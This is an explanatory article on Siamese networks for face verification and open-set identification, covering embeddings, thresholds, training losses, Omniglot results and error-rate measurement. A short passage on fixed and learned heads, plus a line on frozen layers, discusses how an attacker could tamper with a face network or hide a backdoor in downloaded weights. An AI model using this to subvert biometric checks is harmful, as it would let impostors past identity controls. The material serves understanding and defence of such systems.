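# Open-set recognition and one-shot verification with Siamese networks: how match decisions are scored and how they can be subverted

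## What verification and open-set recognition ask a system to decide

Face verification is the automated comparison of two images to decide whether they show the same person. Many people encounter it at an airport, where a gate opens or stays shut depending on the result. *At border control*, the UK government's page for arriving travellers, states that the country's eGates use facial recognition to check a passenger's identity against the photo in the passport. According to *e-Passport Gate Guidance*, the traveller lays the passport face down on a scanner, stands on the footprints on the floor and looks up into a camera until a green light shows that the camera has taken the picture.

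After the green light, the gate's software has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Suppose it uses the neural network from Google described in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). A face detector first crops the camera image tightly around the face. In the later version of the network used for the experiments in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023), the crop is 160 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 76,800 numbers. The network reduces those to an embedding, a list of 128 numbers in the original version and 512 in the later one. The same network, with the same weights, turns the passport photo into a second embedding. (A network that serves both inputs of a pair is called a Siamese, or twin, network.) The software then measures the distance between the two embeddings on a scale from 0 to 4. A threshold of 1.1 classifies every example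 pair in the FaceNet paper correctly. With that threshold, a distance of 0.8 between the traveller's two pictures is a match, and the doors open. At 1.4 they stay shut and a border officer takes over.

At no point did the network need to have seen this traveller before.

### Four tasks

An ordinary image classifier can't do this job because its makers fix a list of K classes before training. The trained network gives each new image a probability for each class, and usually the class with the highest probability is chosen. A network trained on 10,000 people will therefore give the 10,001st person one of the 10,000 names. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification*, point out that the makers of a biometric system often can't know at training time whose faces will turn up. The network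 therefore outputs an embedding, and the system identifies the person by comparing embeddings. In their example, the embeddings of two photos of Rowan Atkinson are 0.12 apart and those of two photos of Bruce Lee are 0.09 apart, while the distance between a photo of one and a photo of the other is 1.11 or 1.32. A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in all four comparisons, and neither man has to be a class in the network.

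A system can perform three tasks by comparing embeddings. In their chapter *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) frame each task as a plain question. The table adds the classifier for contrast. The gallery is the set of references the system holds, and the probe is the new image.

| Task | Question | What the system compares | Possible answers | People absent from training |
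|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Which of the K training classes is this? | The network's own K outputs | One of the K classes | Cannot handle them |
| Verification (1:1) | Is this person who he claims to be? | The probe with one reference | Match or mismatch | Can handle them |
| Closed-set identification (1:N) | Whose face is this? | The probe with the whole gallery | Always a name from the gallery | Can handle them, if the gallery includes them |
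| Open-set identification (1:N) | Do we know this face? | The probe with the whole gallery | A name from the gallery, or "nobody" | Can handle them, in the gallery or not |

Phillips and colleagues treat open-set identification as the general case. The system finds the gallery entry most similar to the probe and returns that entry's name only if the similarity reaches a threshold. In closed-set identification, there is no threshold, and every probe is assumed to come from someone in the gallery. Verification is the special case in which a claimed identity determines in advance which gallery entry the probe is compared with. They also warn that some writers use "1:N" to mean open-set identification and others use it to mean closed-set identification.

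Closed-set identification assumes that everyone presented to the system is in its gallery. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) object that research on face identification has mostly relied on this assumption, although in real systems only a fraction of the people who pass the camera are in the gallery. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which applies the same tasks to heartbeat recordings, still reports closed-set results unless the text states otherwise. A closed-set score measures how well a system identifies people in the gallery, but not how it handles strangers, whom it always matches to someone in the gallery.

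Open-set identification can be computed as repeated verification, and Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe it that way in *SphereFace*, with the probe compared to every identity in the gallery. But Günther and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that a threshold on verification-like scores is a good solution to the open-set problem, and in their tests a method designed to reject unknown classes did better. One reason to expect trouble is that a stranger can be falsely matched in a search by resembling any of the N people in the gallery, whereas at the passport gate they have to resemble one particular person.

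### References, templates and enrolment

Enrolment means creating and storing a person's record. The international vocabulary for biometrics, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), has separate terms for what the record can hold. A reference is anything stored for comparison, including a plain photograph. A template is a stored set of features that the system can compare directly with a probe, which for a Siamese network means a stored embedding. The face image on a passport chip is a reference but not a template, so the gate has to compute its embedding during the check.

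A company that checks staff at the door might store templates instead. Templates are small (Schroff and colleagues needed only 128 bytes per face), and storing them avoids running the network on every reference image at each comparison. However, separately trained networks generally produce different templates for the same face. An operator who replaces the network therefore has to recompute the gallery from the original images or use networks trained to be compatible, an approach Schroff and colleagues also explored.

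ISO/IEC also use separate terms for the system's decision and the fact. A "match" is the system's decision that two samples come from the same person. Two samples that really do come from the same person are "mated", and this has to be established by outside evidence. A verified claim, on this definition, has met a threshold but may still be false.

### Two meanings of "open-set", and one-shot

"Open-set" has two meanings, and a test can be open-set under one but not the other. For Phillips and colleagues and for Günther and colleagues, a test is open-set when some probes show people who are not in the gallery. For Liu and colleagues, it is open-set when the people in the test are absent from the training data. Every useful passport gate is open-set by the second definition, whether or not the traveler matches the passport, because it has to work on people it was not trained on.

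*Primate Face Identification in the Wild* (2019) shows how the meanings differ. Its test used 18 animals whose faces were not in the network's training data. In the closed-set experiment, every animal among the probes also had images in the gallery. For the open-set experiment, the researchers removed the odd-numbered animals from the gallery and kept all their images as probes, so the right answer for those was "nobody". Liu and colleagues would call both experiments open-set. From here on, "open-set identification" means the gallery sense, and people missing from the training data are called "absent from training".

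One-shot means that the system has only one reference for each person. Zehavi and colleagues define open-set recognition by the need to reject unknown classes, and one-shot learning by the single example of each new class. They observe that the best systems for both use embeddings, a simple distance and a fixed threshold. This shared method is probably why people conflate the terms.

A problem can be one-shot without being open-set, or open-set without being one-shot. Naming the pupils in a class photo from one portrait of each is a one-shot problem with a closed set, provided nobody else appears in the photo. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) describes a test that is open-set but not one-shot by design. For that test, 3,000 of 5,319 people were picked at random, and half of each person's images, however many that was, were put into the gallery. All other images became probes,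 including those of people with only a single image, so most of the people in the probes were not in the gallery. The passport gate is a one-shot problem because it has a single reference photo of a traveller who was almost certainly absent from training.

### Where the tasks turn up

The same airport can use more than one of these tasks. The passport gate does verification, because the passport supplies the claim. At boarding, a system can instead search stored photos of many travellers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, studied this one-to-many use in airport transit. Unlocking a phone is also verification, because the owner enrols once and the phone treats each later face as a claim to be the owner. The network has to fit on the phone, and the smallest FaceNet model had 4.3 million parameters, compared with 140 million for one built without that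 limit.

Searching a watchlist is open-set identification with a small gallery, and most passers-by should match no one on the list. *Open-set Face Recognition for Small Galleries Using Siamese Networks* (2021) trained a Siamese network on verification and used its scores to recognise the people on such a list. A less obvious use of open-set identification is checking for duplicate enrolments. An agency searches its gallery before it issues, say, a new identity card, and an honest applicant should match no one.

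A system can link sightings across cameras without a gallery of named people. Zehavi and colleagues give the example of two street cameras that each record the same unknown person; the system only has to decide whether the recordings show the same person. In one proposal discussed in *Open-set Person Re-identification* (2014), a drone patrolling an area would both recognise people again within and between flights and spot a person on a watchlist.

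The same four tasks apply to inputs other than faces, though the network and threshold change. Speaker verification compares a voice with an enrolled voice, and signature verification compares two signatures. Researchers built an early Siamese network for signature verification in the 1990s.

### Distance, cosine and the cone

An embedding is a list of numbers, so it is also an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Most systems care about the arrow's direction and ignore its length. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle θ between them:

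cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The alternative is to scale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere, and to measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two points. FaceNet uses the square of that distance. Multiplying out the square gives

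‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2(1 − cos θ)

A cosine threshold of 0.45 is therefore equivalent to a squared distance threshold of 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, the value in the passport example. For instance, the unit vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.45, 0.893) have a cosine of 0.45. Their coordinates differ by 0.55 and 0.893, and the squares of these differences add up to 1.1. Since the squared distance falls steadily as the cosine rises, the two measures rank all pairs identically by similarity, and any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

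Thresholds are easy to mix up because the same one can be written as a cosine similarity of 0.45, a "cosine distance" (1 − cosine) of 0.55, a Euclidean distance of about 1.05, a squared Euclidean distance of 1.1 or an angle of about 63°. A threshold quoted without its measure means very little. Even with the measure, a value that suits one network may not suit another.

In Zehavi and colleagues' picture of a good network, all the images of one person point in roughly the same direction and form a narrow cone with its tip at the origin. Other people's cones are spread around the sphere. In three dimensions the sphere would soon fill up, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for an enormous number of cones that are almost perpendicular to one another. The system can therefore also handle people absent from training, because a new face only needs a direction that no one else is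 using.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√d. For d = 512 that is about 0.044, so two random directions are usually within two or three degrees of a right angle, and their squared distance is close to 2. The maximum, 4, would require exactly opposite directions. A cosine of 0.45 is about ten times the typical deviation, so if strangers' faces were random directions, practically no two of them would match.

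Photos can be far from a person's average direction and still match each other, so the word "narrow" can mislead. Most of a high-dimensional cone lies near its edge, as Zehavi and colleagues note, so two photos of one person are seldom close to 0° apart. Suppose each photo sits at an angle α from the cone's axis, in a random sideways direction. The two sideways components are then nearly perpendicular and contribute almost nothing to the cosine between the photos, which is about cos²α. This equals 0.45 when α is about 48°.

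Real faces are also harder to separate than random arrows. Liu and colleagues write that, ideally, the largest distance between two images of the same person should be smaller than the smallest distance between images of different people, so that a single threshold would classify every pair correctly. They add that this is hard to achieve because one person's face varies a lot and different people can look alike. Zehavi and colleagues measured the angles for FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face pairs, and found that the threshold separated most same-person pairs from most different-person pairs, with some overlap. The overlap was larger on SLLFW, a harder version whose different-person pairs another network had placed close together.

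## Training or choosing the twin network

The network's training largely determines how much the distances for same-person and different-person pairs overlap. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. The right output for an ordinary classifier is a name, but nobody knows which 128 numbers an embedding network should produce for a given face. The designer knows only which images belong close together, so the loss must be based on that.

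### Signatures, then faces

The first twin networks already had most of the parts of a current system. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) used one to check signatures written on a pen tablet. Each customer's reference had to fit in 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card. They resampled each signature to 200 points, with eight features per point, such as position, speed and whether the pen touched the tablet. Two copies of one network each turned a signature into a vector, and the output was the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The target similarity was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person, and −0.9 or −1 if one of the two was a forgery.

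Verification needs only one copy of the network. The system computes a vector for the new signature and compares it with a stored model. Bromley and colleagues built this model from the signer's last six signatures, so their system wasn't one-shot. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, their best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. They could cut the vector from a smaller network to 38 one-byte numbers without losing accuracy.

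A target of −1 can't work for many people at once, because if B's and C's vectors are both opposite to A's, they point the same way as each other. Only a tenth of the training pairs combined genuine signatures by different signers, so the conflict was small. With thousands of faces, it would occur throughout the training data.

In 2005, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun applied twin networks to faces in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. They trained a convolutional twin network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, and tested it on people absent from training. Their harder test used a collection from Purdue University in which dark glasses or scarves partly hide many of the faces. They trained on 96 people from this collection and 187 from another, and kept 40 for the test. At a threshold that accepted 5% of different-person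 pairs, the network rejected 19% of same-person pairs, compared with 0.8% on unused image pairs of people who were in the training data. The 283 people used for training are a small sample, and a network can do much worse on new faces than on those it learned from.

### Losses on pairs and triplets

Chopra and colleagues also explained why a loss can't simply reward small distances between images of one person. The network could then reach a perfect score by giving every image the same embedding. The loss needs a second term that pushes different people apart, and Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, wrote the resulting contrastive loss in a simple form:

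L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

D is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, Y is 0 for a same-person pair and 1 for a different-person pair, and m is a margin chosen in advance. If m = 1, a same-person pair at distance 0.5 has a loss of 0.125, which reaches zero only when the two embeddings coincide. A different-person pair at 0.5 also has a loss of 0.125, but at 1.2 its loss is zero and training doesn't push it further apart. Hadsell and colleagues compare same-person pairs to springs that always pull their ends together, and different-person pairs to springs that push their ends apart until they are m apart. The margin removes the conflict in the signature network because no two embeddings have to be opposite.

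The labels are still absolute, though. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) objects that "similar" and "dissimilar" depend on context: in a dataset of random objects, two different people might count as similar. The triplet loss avoids this by comparing two distances with each other. FaceNet, the Google network from the passport example, uses it. Each training example has an anchor image a, a positive p (another image of the same person) and a negative n (an image of someone else), and the loss is

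L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α)

with a margin α of 0.2. It is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least α, in squared distance.

Two-dimensional embeddings are enough to compute a triplet loss by hand. Let the anchor be a = (1, 0), the positive p = (0.8, 0.6) and the negative n = (0.75, −0.66), all of length 1 up to rounding.

- Anchor to positive: 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.
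- Anchor to negative: 0.25² + 0.66² ≈ 0.06 + 0.44 = 0.50.
- Loss: 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.10.

The stranger is already farther away than the second photo, but not by enough. If training moves n to (0.6, −0.8), its squared distance becomes 0.80 and the sum falls to −0.20, so the loss is 0.

Most triplets look like that last one and contribute nothing to training. There are also far too many to use them all, since 10,000 people with 20 images each give about 760 billion. Schroff and colleagues therefore chose triplets inside each batch of about 1,800 images while training ran. They found that always choosing the closest stranger could make the network collapse early on and give every image the same embedding. So they preferred negatives that were farther away than the positive but still within the margin, like n in the example. Otherwise, FaceNet is a plain convolutional network with its output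 scaled to length 1. It was trained on at least 100 million face images of about 8 million people, a larger dataset than any before it.

### Koch's network and the Omniglot tests

Also in 2015, Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov published the twin network that most tutorials copy. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn once by 20 different people. Omniglot has many classes with few examples each, which makes it a small-scale stand-in for face recognition.

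Both drawings go through the same branch. A blog post by sorenbouma, who re-implemented the network, lists the layers: four convolutional ones with 64, 128, 128 and 256 filters, then a fully connected layer that outputs 4,096 numbers. Next, the network subtracts one list from the other, number by number, and drops the signs. This absolute difference makes the order of the two drawings irrelevant. An output layer then multiplies each of the 4,096 differences by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

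p = σ(α₁|h₁ − g₁| + … + α₄₀₉₆|h₄₀₉₆ − g₄₀₉₆| + b)

Here h and g are the two embeddings, the α's are the learned weights and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without the constant b, two identical drawings would always score exactly 0.5. Kricheli (2021) omits b in *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition*, seminar slides that share the title of Koch's paper. The re-implementation includes it, as its total of 38,951,745 parameters shows. The output layer has 4,097 of those (4,096 weights and b), and the fully connected layer before it has about 37.8 million.

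The loss is cross-entropy, −log p for a same-character pair and −log(1 − p) for a different-character pair. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the characters are the same and 2.3 if they aren't. Kricheli reports that Koch and colleagues trained on up to 150,000 pairs from 30 alphabets. They then added eight slightly rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted copies of each pair, for 1.35 million in all. They stopped training when the error on a separate set of one-shot tasks had not fallen for 20 passes through the data.

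*Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) lists the network's results next to later ones. The network was right 93.42% of the time on verification, which means deciding whether two drawings from ten unseen alphabets show the same character. It scored 92.0% on the 20-way one-shot test, in which it is given one drawing of each of 20 characters from an unseen alphabet and has to pick which character a new drawing by someone else shows. On the same test, guessing gives 5%, picking the nearest neighbour 21.7%, a simpler Siamese network 58.3%, and people 95.5%.

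The network can score almost the same on the 20-way test as on single same-or-different decisions because the 20-way test has no threshold. The right character only has to score higher than the other 19, even if all 20 probabilities are far too high or too low. If the network instead had to get all 20 same-or-different decisions right, and each were independently right 93.42% of the time, it would succeed in only about 26% of tasks (0.9342²⁰ ≈ 0.26). The 20-way test is closed-set identification, so the right character is always among the 20 and the network never has to reject an unknown one.

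The network also reached about 70% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one reference per digit and no retraining. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but well below its Omniglot score, even though digits are also handwritten characters. The extra training tricks seem to matter too, since sorenbouma's version, which left out the distorted copies and several other refinements, averaged about 83% on the 20-way test.

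The comparator by Shyam and colleagues alternates between glimpses of two images, with each glimpse depending on the earlier ones of both. Combined with convolutional layers, it reached 96.10% on Omniglot verification, against 94.61% for the best of their twin networks. On small images of faces the gap was similar, 81.73% against 79.48%. The drawback is that the comparator doesn't produce a separate embedding for each image, so a system with 10,000 people in its gallery would have to run it 10,000 times for each new face. A twin network would run once and then compare the new embedding with stored templates arithmetically.

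### Fixed and learned heads

Koch's network and FaceNet differ in the head, the part that comes after the embeddings. FaceNet's head is fixed and has no trained parameters. It computes the distance between two embeddings by a formula and compares it with a threshold, the only number the operator sets. Koch's learned head has 4,097 parameters and outputs a probability.

The learned head is more flexible than the fixed one. If all its weights are equal and negative, it reduces to a fixed head, because p then exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum of the absolute differences is below some threshold. With unequal weights it can rank pairs differently. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, the weights are −4, −1 and 0, and b = 1. A pair with differences 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 gives a weighted sum, including b, of 0.3 and p = 0.57, a match. A pair with differences 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 gives −1.5 and p = 0.18,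 a mismatch. A fixed head that adds up the differences would put the second pair closer together (0.8 against 1.3), but the learned head gives the first difference the most weight and ignores the third. A weight can even be positive, so that a larger difference makes a match more likely, in which case the output is no longer a distance in any ordinary sense.

The match probability p from a learned head depends on the share of same-class pairs in its training data. If half the training pairs are same-class, a p of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 among pairs mixed in that proportion. In a search where only one comparison in 1,000 involves the right person, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 1%. A learned head therefore also needs a threshold, and there is no special reason to set it at 0.5.

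The choice of head affects how an attacker could tamper with the system. With a fixed head, all the trained weights are in the embedding network, and the attacker knows exactly which geometry determines the decision. Rotating all embeddings together changes no distances or angles, so it changes no decisions. If the attacker collapses one direction, they can calculate which pairs move closer. With a learned head, the same rotation would disrupt the differences that the head has learned to weigh, and the effect of collapsing a direction depends on the head's weights. The attacker could edit the head instead, but this is an imprecise way to target one person, because the head receives only the difference between two embeddings, and quite different people can produce similar differences.

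### Training as a classifier

Developers train most current face networks as ordinary classifiers on a fixed list of people, rather than on pairs of images. Such a classifier can't handle anyone outside the list, so after training they remove the final layer, which assigns each face to a person on it.

The classifier's final layer holds one vector of weights for each of the K training people. If the software scales these vectors and the embedding to length 1, the score for person j is cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and that person's vector. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

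p(y) = exp(s cos θ_y) / (exp(s cos θ₁) + … + exp(s cos θ_K))

where y is the right person and s is a constant, often 64. The loss is −log p(y). Each person's vector becomes the axis of that person's cone, and training moves the embeddings towards the right axis and away from the others.

Training with plain softmax can stop pulling photos of the same person together before they are close enough for verification. Suppose an image lies 50° from its own person's axis and 70° from the nearest other axis. With s = 64 the loss is practically zero, so further training barely moves the image closer to its axis. Yet two photos of one person, each 50° from the axis, typically have a cosine of only cos² 50° ≈ 0.41, which is below the passport example's threshold of 0.45.

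Large-margin losses stay high until the image is nearer to its axis. SphereFace (Liu and colleagues) multiplies the angle to the correct axis by a whole number, CosFace (Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a constant from the cosine, and ArcFace (Deng and colleagues, 2019) adds a constant to the angle. The table shows how close an image of person 1 must be to its own axis if person 2's axis is 70° away.

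| Loss | Condition for person 1 to outscore person 2 | Typical margin m | Largest θ₁ if θ₂ = 70° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | cos θ₁ > cos θ₂ | None | 70° |
| SphereFace | cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂ | 4 | 17.5° |
| CosFace | cos θ₁ − m > cos θ₂ | 0.35 | 46° |
| ArcFace | cos(θ₁ + m) > cos θ₂ | 0.5 radians (28.6°) | 41° |

At ArcFace's 41°, two photos of one person typically have a cosine of about 0.56, which is above the threshold. SphereFace's condition is so strict that Liu and colleagues had to mix in plain softmax at the start of training. The margin is applied only in training, so a deployed system compares plain cosines or distances.

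A classifier trained on 10,000 people can also help to recognise the 10,001st. Its final layer only measures angles to fixed axes, so the earlier layers must bring each person's photos together across lighting, pose and age, using one set of weights for everybody. With enough people in the training data, memorising individual quirks is harder than finding features that distinguish faces in general, and a new face has those features too. The features therefore tend to work for new people, but nothing guarantees that they will work for a particular stranger.

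*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that a simple network trained to classify 964 Omniglot characters had a 13.5% error rate in the 20-way one-shot test on new alphabets, where guessing would give 95%. Koch's twin network had an 8.0% error rate, but it was trained with much more augmented data. The number of training classes seems to matter a lot. Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network, an embedding network that practises on many small one-shot tasks. Its error rate was 13.7% after training on 964 characters and about 30% after training on 146. When they added rotated characters as new classes, for 3,856 in all, the rate fell to 6.0%. Someone choosing a face network should therefore ask how many people were in its training data, and how varied they were, before asking which margin it used.

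After training, developers delete the final layer, which is no longer needed, and keep the embedding network. The final layer's vectors represent the people in the training set, who may never use the deployed system. With a million people and 512 numbers per embedding, that layer would hold 512 million weights. The embedding network becomes a twin network only when a system applies it to two images. A network's name doesn't establish how it was trained. For example, the widely downloaded open-source FaceNet with 512 outputs was trained as a classifier, without triplets.

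Vendors submit compiled software to NIST's tests and don't have to disclose the network or the loss, so it is hard to say exactly what the leading commercial systems of 2025 and 2026 use. Most published research networks are still trained as classifiers. AdaFace (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) adapts the margin to the quality of each image, so that training puts less emphasis on faces too blurred to recognise. LVFace, which researchers at ByteDance published in 2025, also learns by classifying identities, but it replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another.

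### Retraining only the last layer

Few operators have millions of labelled faces, so they usually download a trained embedding network. If it does poorly on images from their own cameras, they retrain only its last layer. The classifier's final layer has already been removed, so this is the layer that outputs the embedding.

In the open-source FaceNet, the last layer turns 1,792 features into 512 numbers, using 1,792 × 512 = 917,504 of the network's roughly 23 million weights. The operator freezes all the earlier layers, runs each training image through them once and stores the resulting 1,792 features. The operator then trains the last layer on the stored features with a triplet or large-margin loss. The features for 100,000 images take up about 0.7 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can handle the training.

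Retraining only the last layer takes less computation and suits a small dataset. A few thousand images are too few to determine 23 million weights, and changing all the weights risks losing what the network learned from a much larger collection. The last layer can stretch, shrink and mix the existing features, so it can reduce the influence of one that varies with the lighting at a particular door. It can't add a feature that the frozen layers never computed. If those layers were trained on daylight photos and discard information that matters in infrared ones, more of the network has to be retrained. In Koch's network, retraining only the last layer would save very little, because the layer that outputs the embedding holds 97% of the parameters.

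Early experiments with twin networks support partial retraining. *Deep Learning-Based Image Kernel for Inductive Transfer* (2015) combined a twin network with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The combination did reasonably well on new classes without retraining, and it beat the alternatives after partial retraining on a few samples of those classes. A one-shot task, however, has only one reference per class, and sorenbouma warns that fitting even the last layer to those references is enough to overfit them. The retraining images should therefore come from a separate group of people with several photos each, and should not include the enrolled references.

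When an operator retrains one layer of a downloaded network and freezes the rest, the frozen layers keep their downloaded weights, including anything a previous owner hid in them. Retraining changes every embedding, so the operator has to recompute the templates and set a new threshold, as with any new network.

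## Setting the match threshold and measuring errors on pairs

An embedding network outputs vectors, but its user must choose how close two of them have to be to count as a match. Suppose a company wants to check the faces of its 2,000 employees at the door, where each also shows a card with a name. The company has two photos of each employee and has downloaded a network whose training data included none of these people. It needs to choose a threshold and find out how often the system will be wrong at that threshold.

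It can get both from its own photos in five steps:

1. Split the employees at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. In the first group, pair the two photos of each person, which gives 1,000 mated pairs. Then pair one photo of each person with one photo of everyone else, which gives 499,500 non-mated pairs.
3. Compute the embeddings and the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Choose a threshold from these scores.
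5. Form the same kinds of pairs in the second group, apply the threshold unchanged and count the errors.

The company should split the data by person rather than by pair, so that no face appears in both groups and the second group tests the threshold on new people. If it picks the threshold at which exactly 50 of the first group's 499,500 non-mated pairs match, the error rate on that group will be about 1 in 10,000 no matter how good the network is. The company therefore needs the second group to find out if the real rate is higher.

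Testing on people from the training data would be even worse, because a network can reject far more mated pairs from new people than from people it was trained on, as Chopra and colleagues' network did.

### The two error rates and their curves

At a threshold t, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are simple proportions:

FMR(t) = non-mated pairs with a similarity of at least t ÷ all non-mated pairs

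FNMR(t) = mated pairs with a similarity below t ÷ all mated pairs

If the system measures distance instead of similarity, the inequalities are reversed.

To see how the threshold affects the error rates, suppose five mated pairs have cosines of 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.38, and five non-mated pairs have cosines of 0.41, 0.22, 0.10, 0.03 and −0.06. At a threshold of 0.45, no non-mated pair matches, but the mated pair at 0.38 is rejected, so the FMR is 0% and the FNMR is 20%. At 0.35, all the mated pairs match, but so does the non-mated pair at 0.41, so the FMR is 20% and the FNMR is 0%. At 0.40, both rates are 20%. No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because the non-mated pair at 0.41 scores higher than the mated pair at 0.38.

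As the threshold rises, the FMR falls or stays the same, while the FNMR rises or stays the same. A network's error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and two kinds of plot show their range. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of mated pairs that match, 1 − FNMR, against the FMR. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the FNMR against the FMR, usually on logarithmic axes. These axes separate small rates, such as an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a million, which would both sit at the edge of the plot on a linear scale.

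The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal, which is 20% in the example. It is useful for comparing networks without first agreeing on a threshold. But few operators would want to run a system at the EER threshold. With an EER of 1%, one in a hundred strangers with a stolen card would get through the company's door. Two networks with the same EER can also have very different FNMRs at an FMR of 1 in a million, where a border agency might want to operate.

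Most serious evaluations therefore fix the FMR and report the resulting FNMR. If the company wants an FMR of 1 in 10,000, it sorts its non-mated scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 50th score. The FNMR is then the share of mated pairs that score below the threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, as NIST puts it in a set of slides, so the choice of target is not a technical matter.

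One way to choose the target is to put a price on each error. If a fraction q of the people at the door are impostors, the expected cost per person is

cost = q × FMR × (cost of a false match) + (1 − q) × FNMR × (cost of a false non-match)

With one impostor in 10,000, the two rates carry equal weight only if letting in an impostor does about 10,000 times as much harm as turning away an employee. If it does more harm than that, the company should accept a higher FNMR to get a lower FMR. Operators rarely know q or the size of either harm precisely, which is probably why most pick a round number for the FMR.

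### From matches to acceptances

A false match is an error in a single comparison, but the people using a verification system care about its final decision. The ISO standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), therefore distinguishes comparison errors from transaction errors. It defines the false accept rate as the proportion of verification transactions with false claims that the system accepts, and the false reject rate as the proportion of those with true claims that it rejects. One transaction can include several attempts, and some attempts end before a comparison is made.

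Suppose the FNMR is 2%, and in 1% of attempts the camera gets no usable picture. If employees have one attempt, the false reject rate is 1% + 99% × 2% = 2.98%. If they have three, and each attempt fails independently, it drops to about 0.003%. The real figure would be much higher, because the same outdated photo or badly placed lamp can spoil all three attempts. Extra attempts also help impostors. At an FMR of 0.1%, three attempts give a stranger up to a 0.3% chance of being accepted.

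An attempt can also fail before the comparison even when the system has a picture. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe a typical face recognition system as a chain in which one network finds the face, another checks that it is live and not, say, a printed photo, and a third computes the embedding. An honest employee who fails the liveness check counts as a false rejection but not as a false non-match.

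A false match doesn't always lead to a false acceptance. Biometric Update, a trade publication, points out that the meaning of "false acceptance" depends on what the person claims. Someone who applies for an identity card claims, in effect, not to be in the gallery yet. If the system falsely matches this person to an existing cardholder, it rejects an honest applicant. The terms "false match" and "false non-match" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only the comparison.

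The ISO standard does not cover deliberate attempts to subvert a system. A false accept rate measured by its rules therefore shows how often the system accepts strangers who present their own ordinary faces, not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

The best-known public test of face verification, *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), follows much the same steps as the company. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected 13,233 photos of 5,749 people from news articles, and only 1,680 of them appear in more than one photo. The task is to decide whether two photos show the same person, and no one in the test pairs may appear in the training pairs.

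LFW has two parts. Researchers can use the first, with 1,600 mated and 1,600 non-mated pairs, as often as they like while they develop a method. The second, for the final result, has 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs, divided into ten folds with 300 of each. No person appears in more than one fold. The researcher sets the threshold on nine folds, counts the errors on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been used once for testing. The reported accuracy is the average over the ten rounds.

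When Zehavi and colleagues tested the open-source FaceNet this way, they kept the network's weights fixed and used the nine folds only to pick the distance threshold with the highest accuracy. One set of weights, trained on the VGGFace2 face dataset, reached 99.35%. Because each round picks its own threshold, that figure measures the accuracy of the whole procedure rather than of a single threshold an operator could copy.

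Huang and colleagues also require the software to judge each test pair independently of the others, and they ask for the standard error of the mean accuracy, which is the standard deviation of the ten fold accuracies divided by √10. At 99.35% accuracy, a fold of 600 pairs contains about four errors. Chance alone would make the fold accuracies vary by about 0.33 percentage points, for a standard error of about 0.1 points, so a network that scored 99.45% would not be clearly better.

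Labelling errors also limit the test near the top of the scale. The collection's home page, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, lists six pairs in the final part that are wrongly labelled as mated, with a request that researchers leave them uncorrected so that results stay comparable. A system that judged every pair correctly would therefore be marked wrong on six of the 6,000 pairs and score 99.90%, and a system could score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

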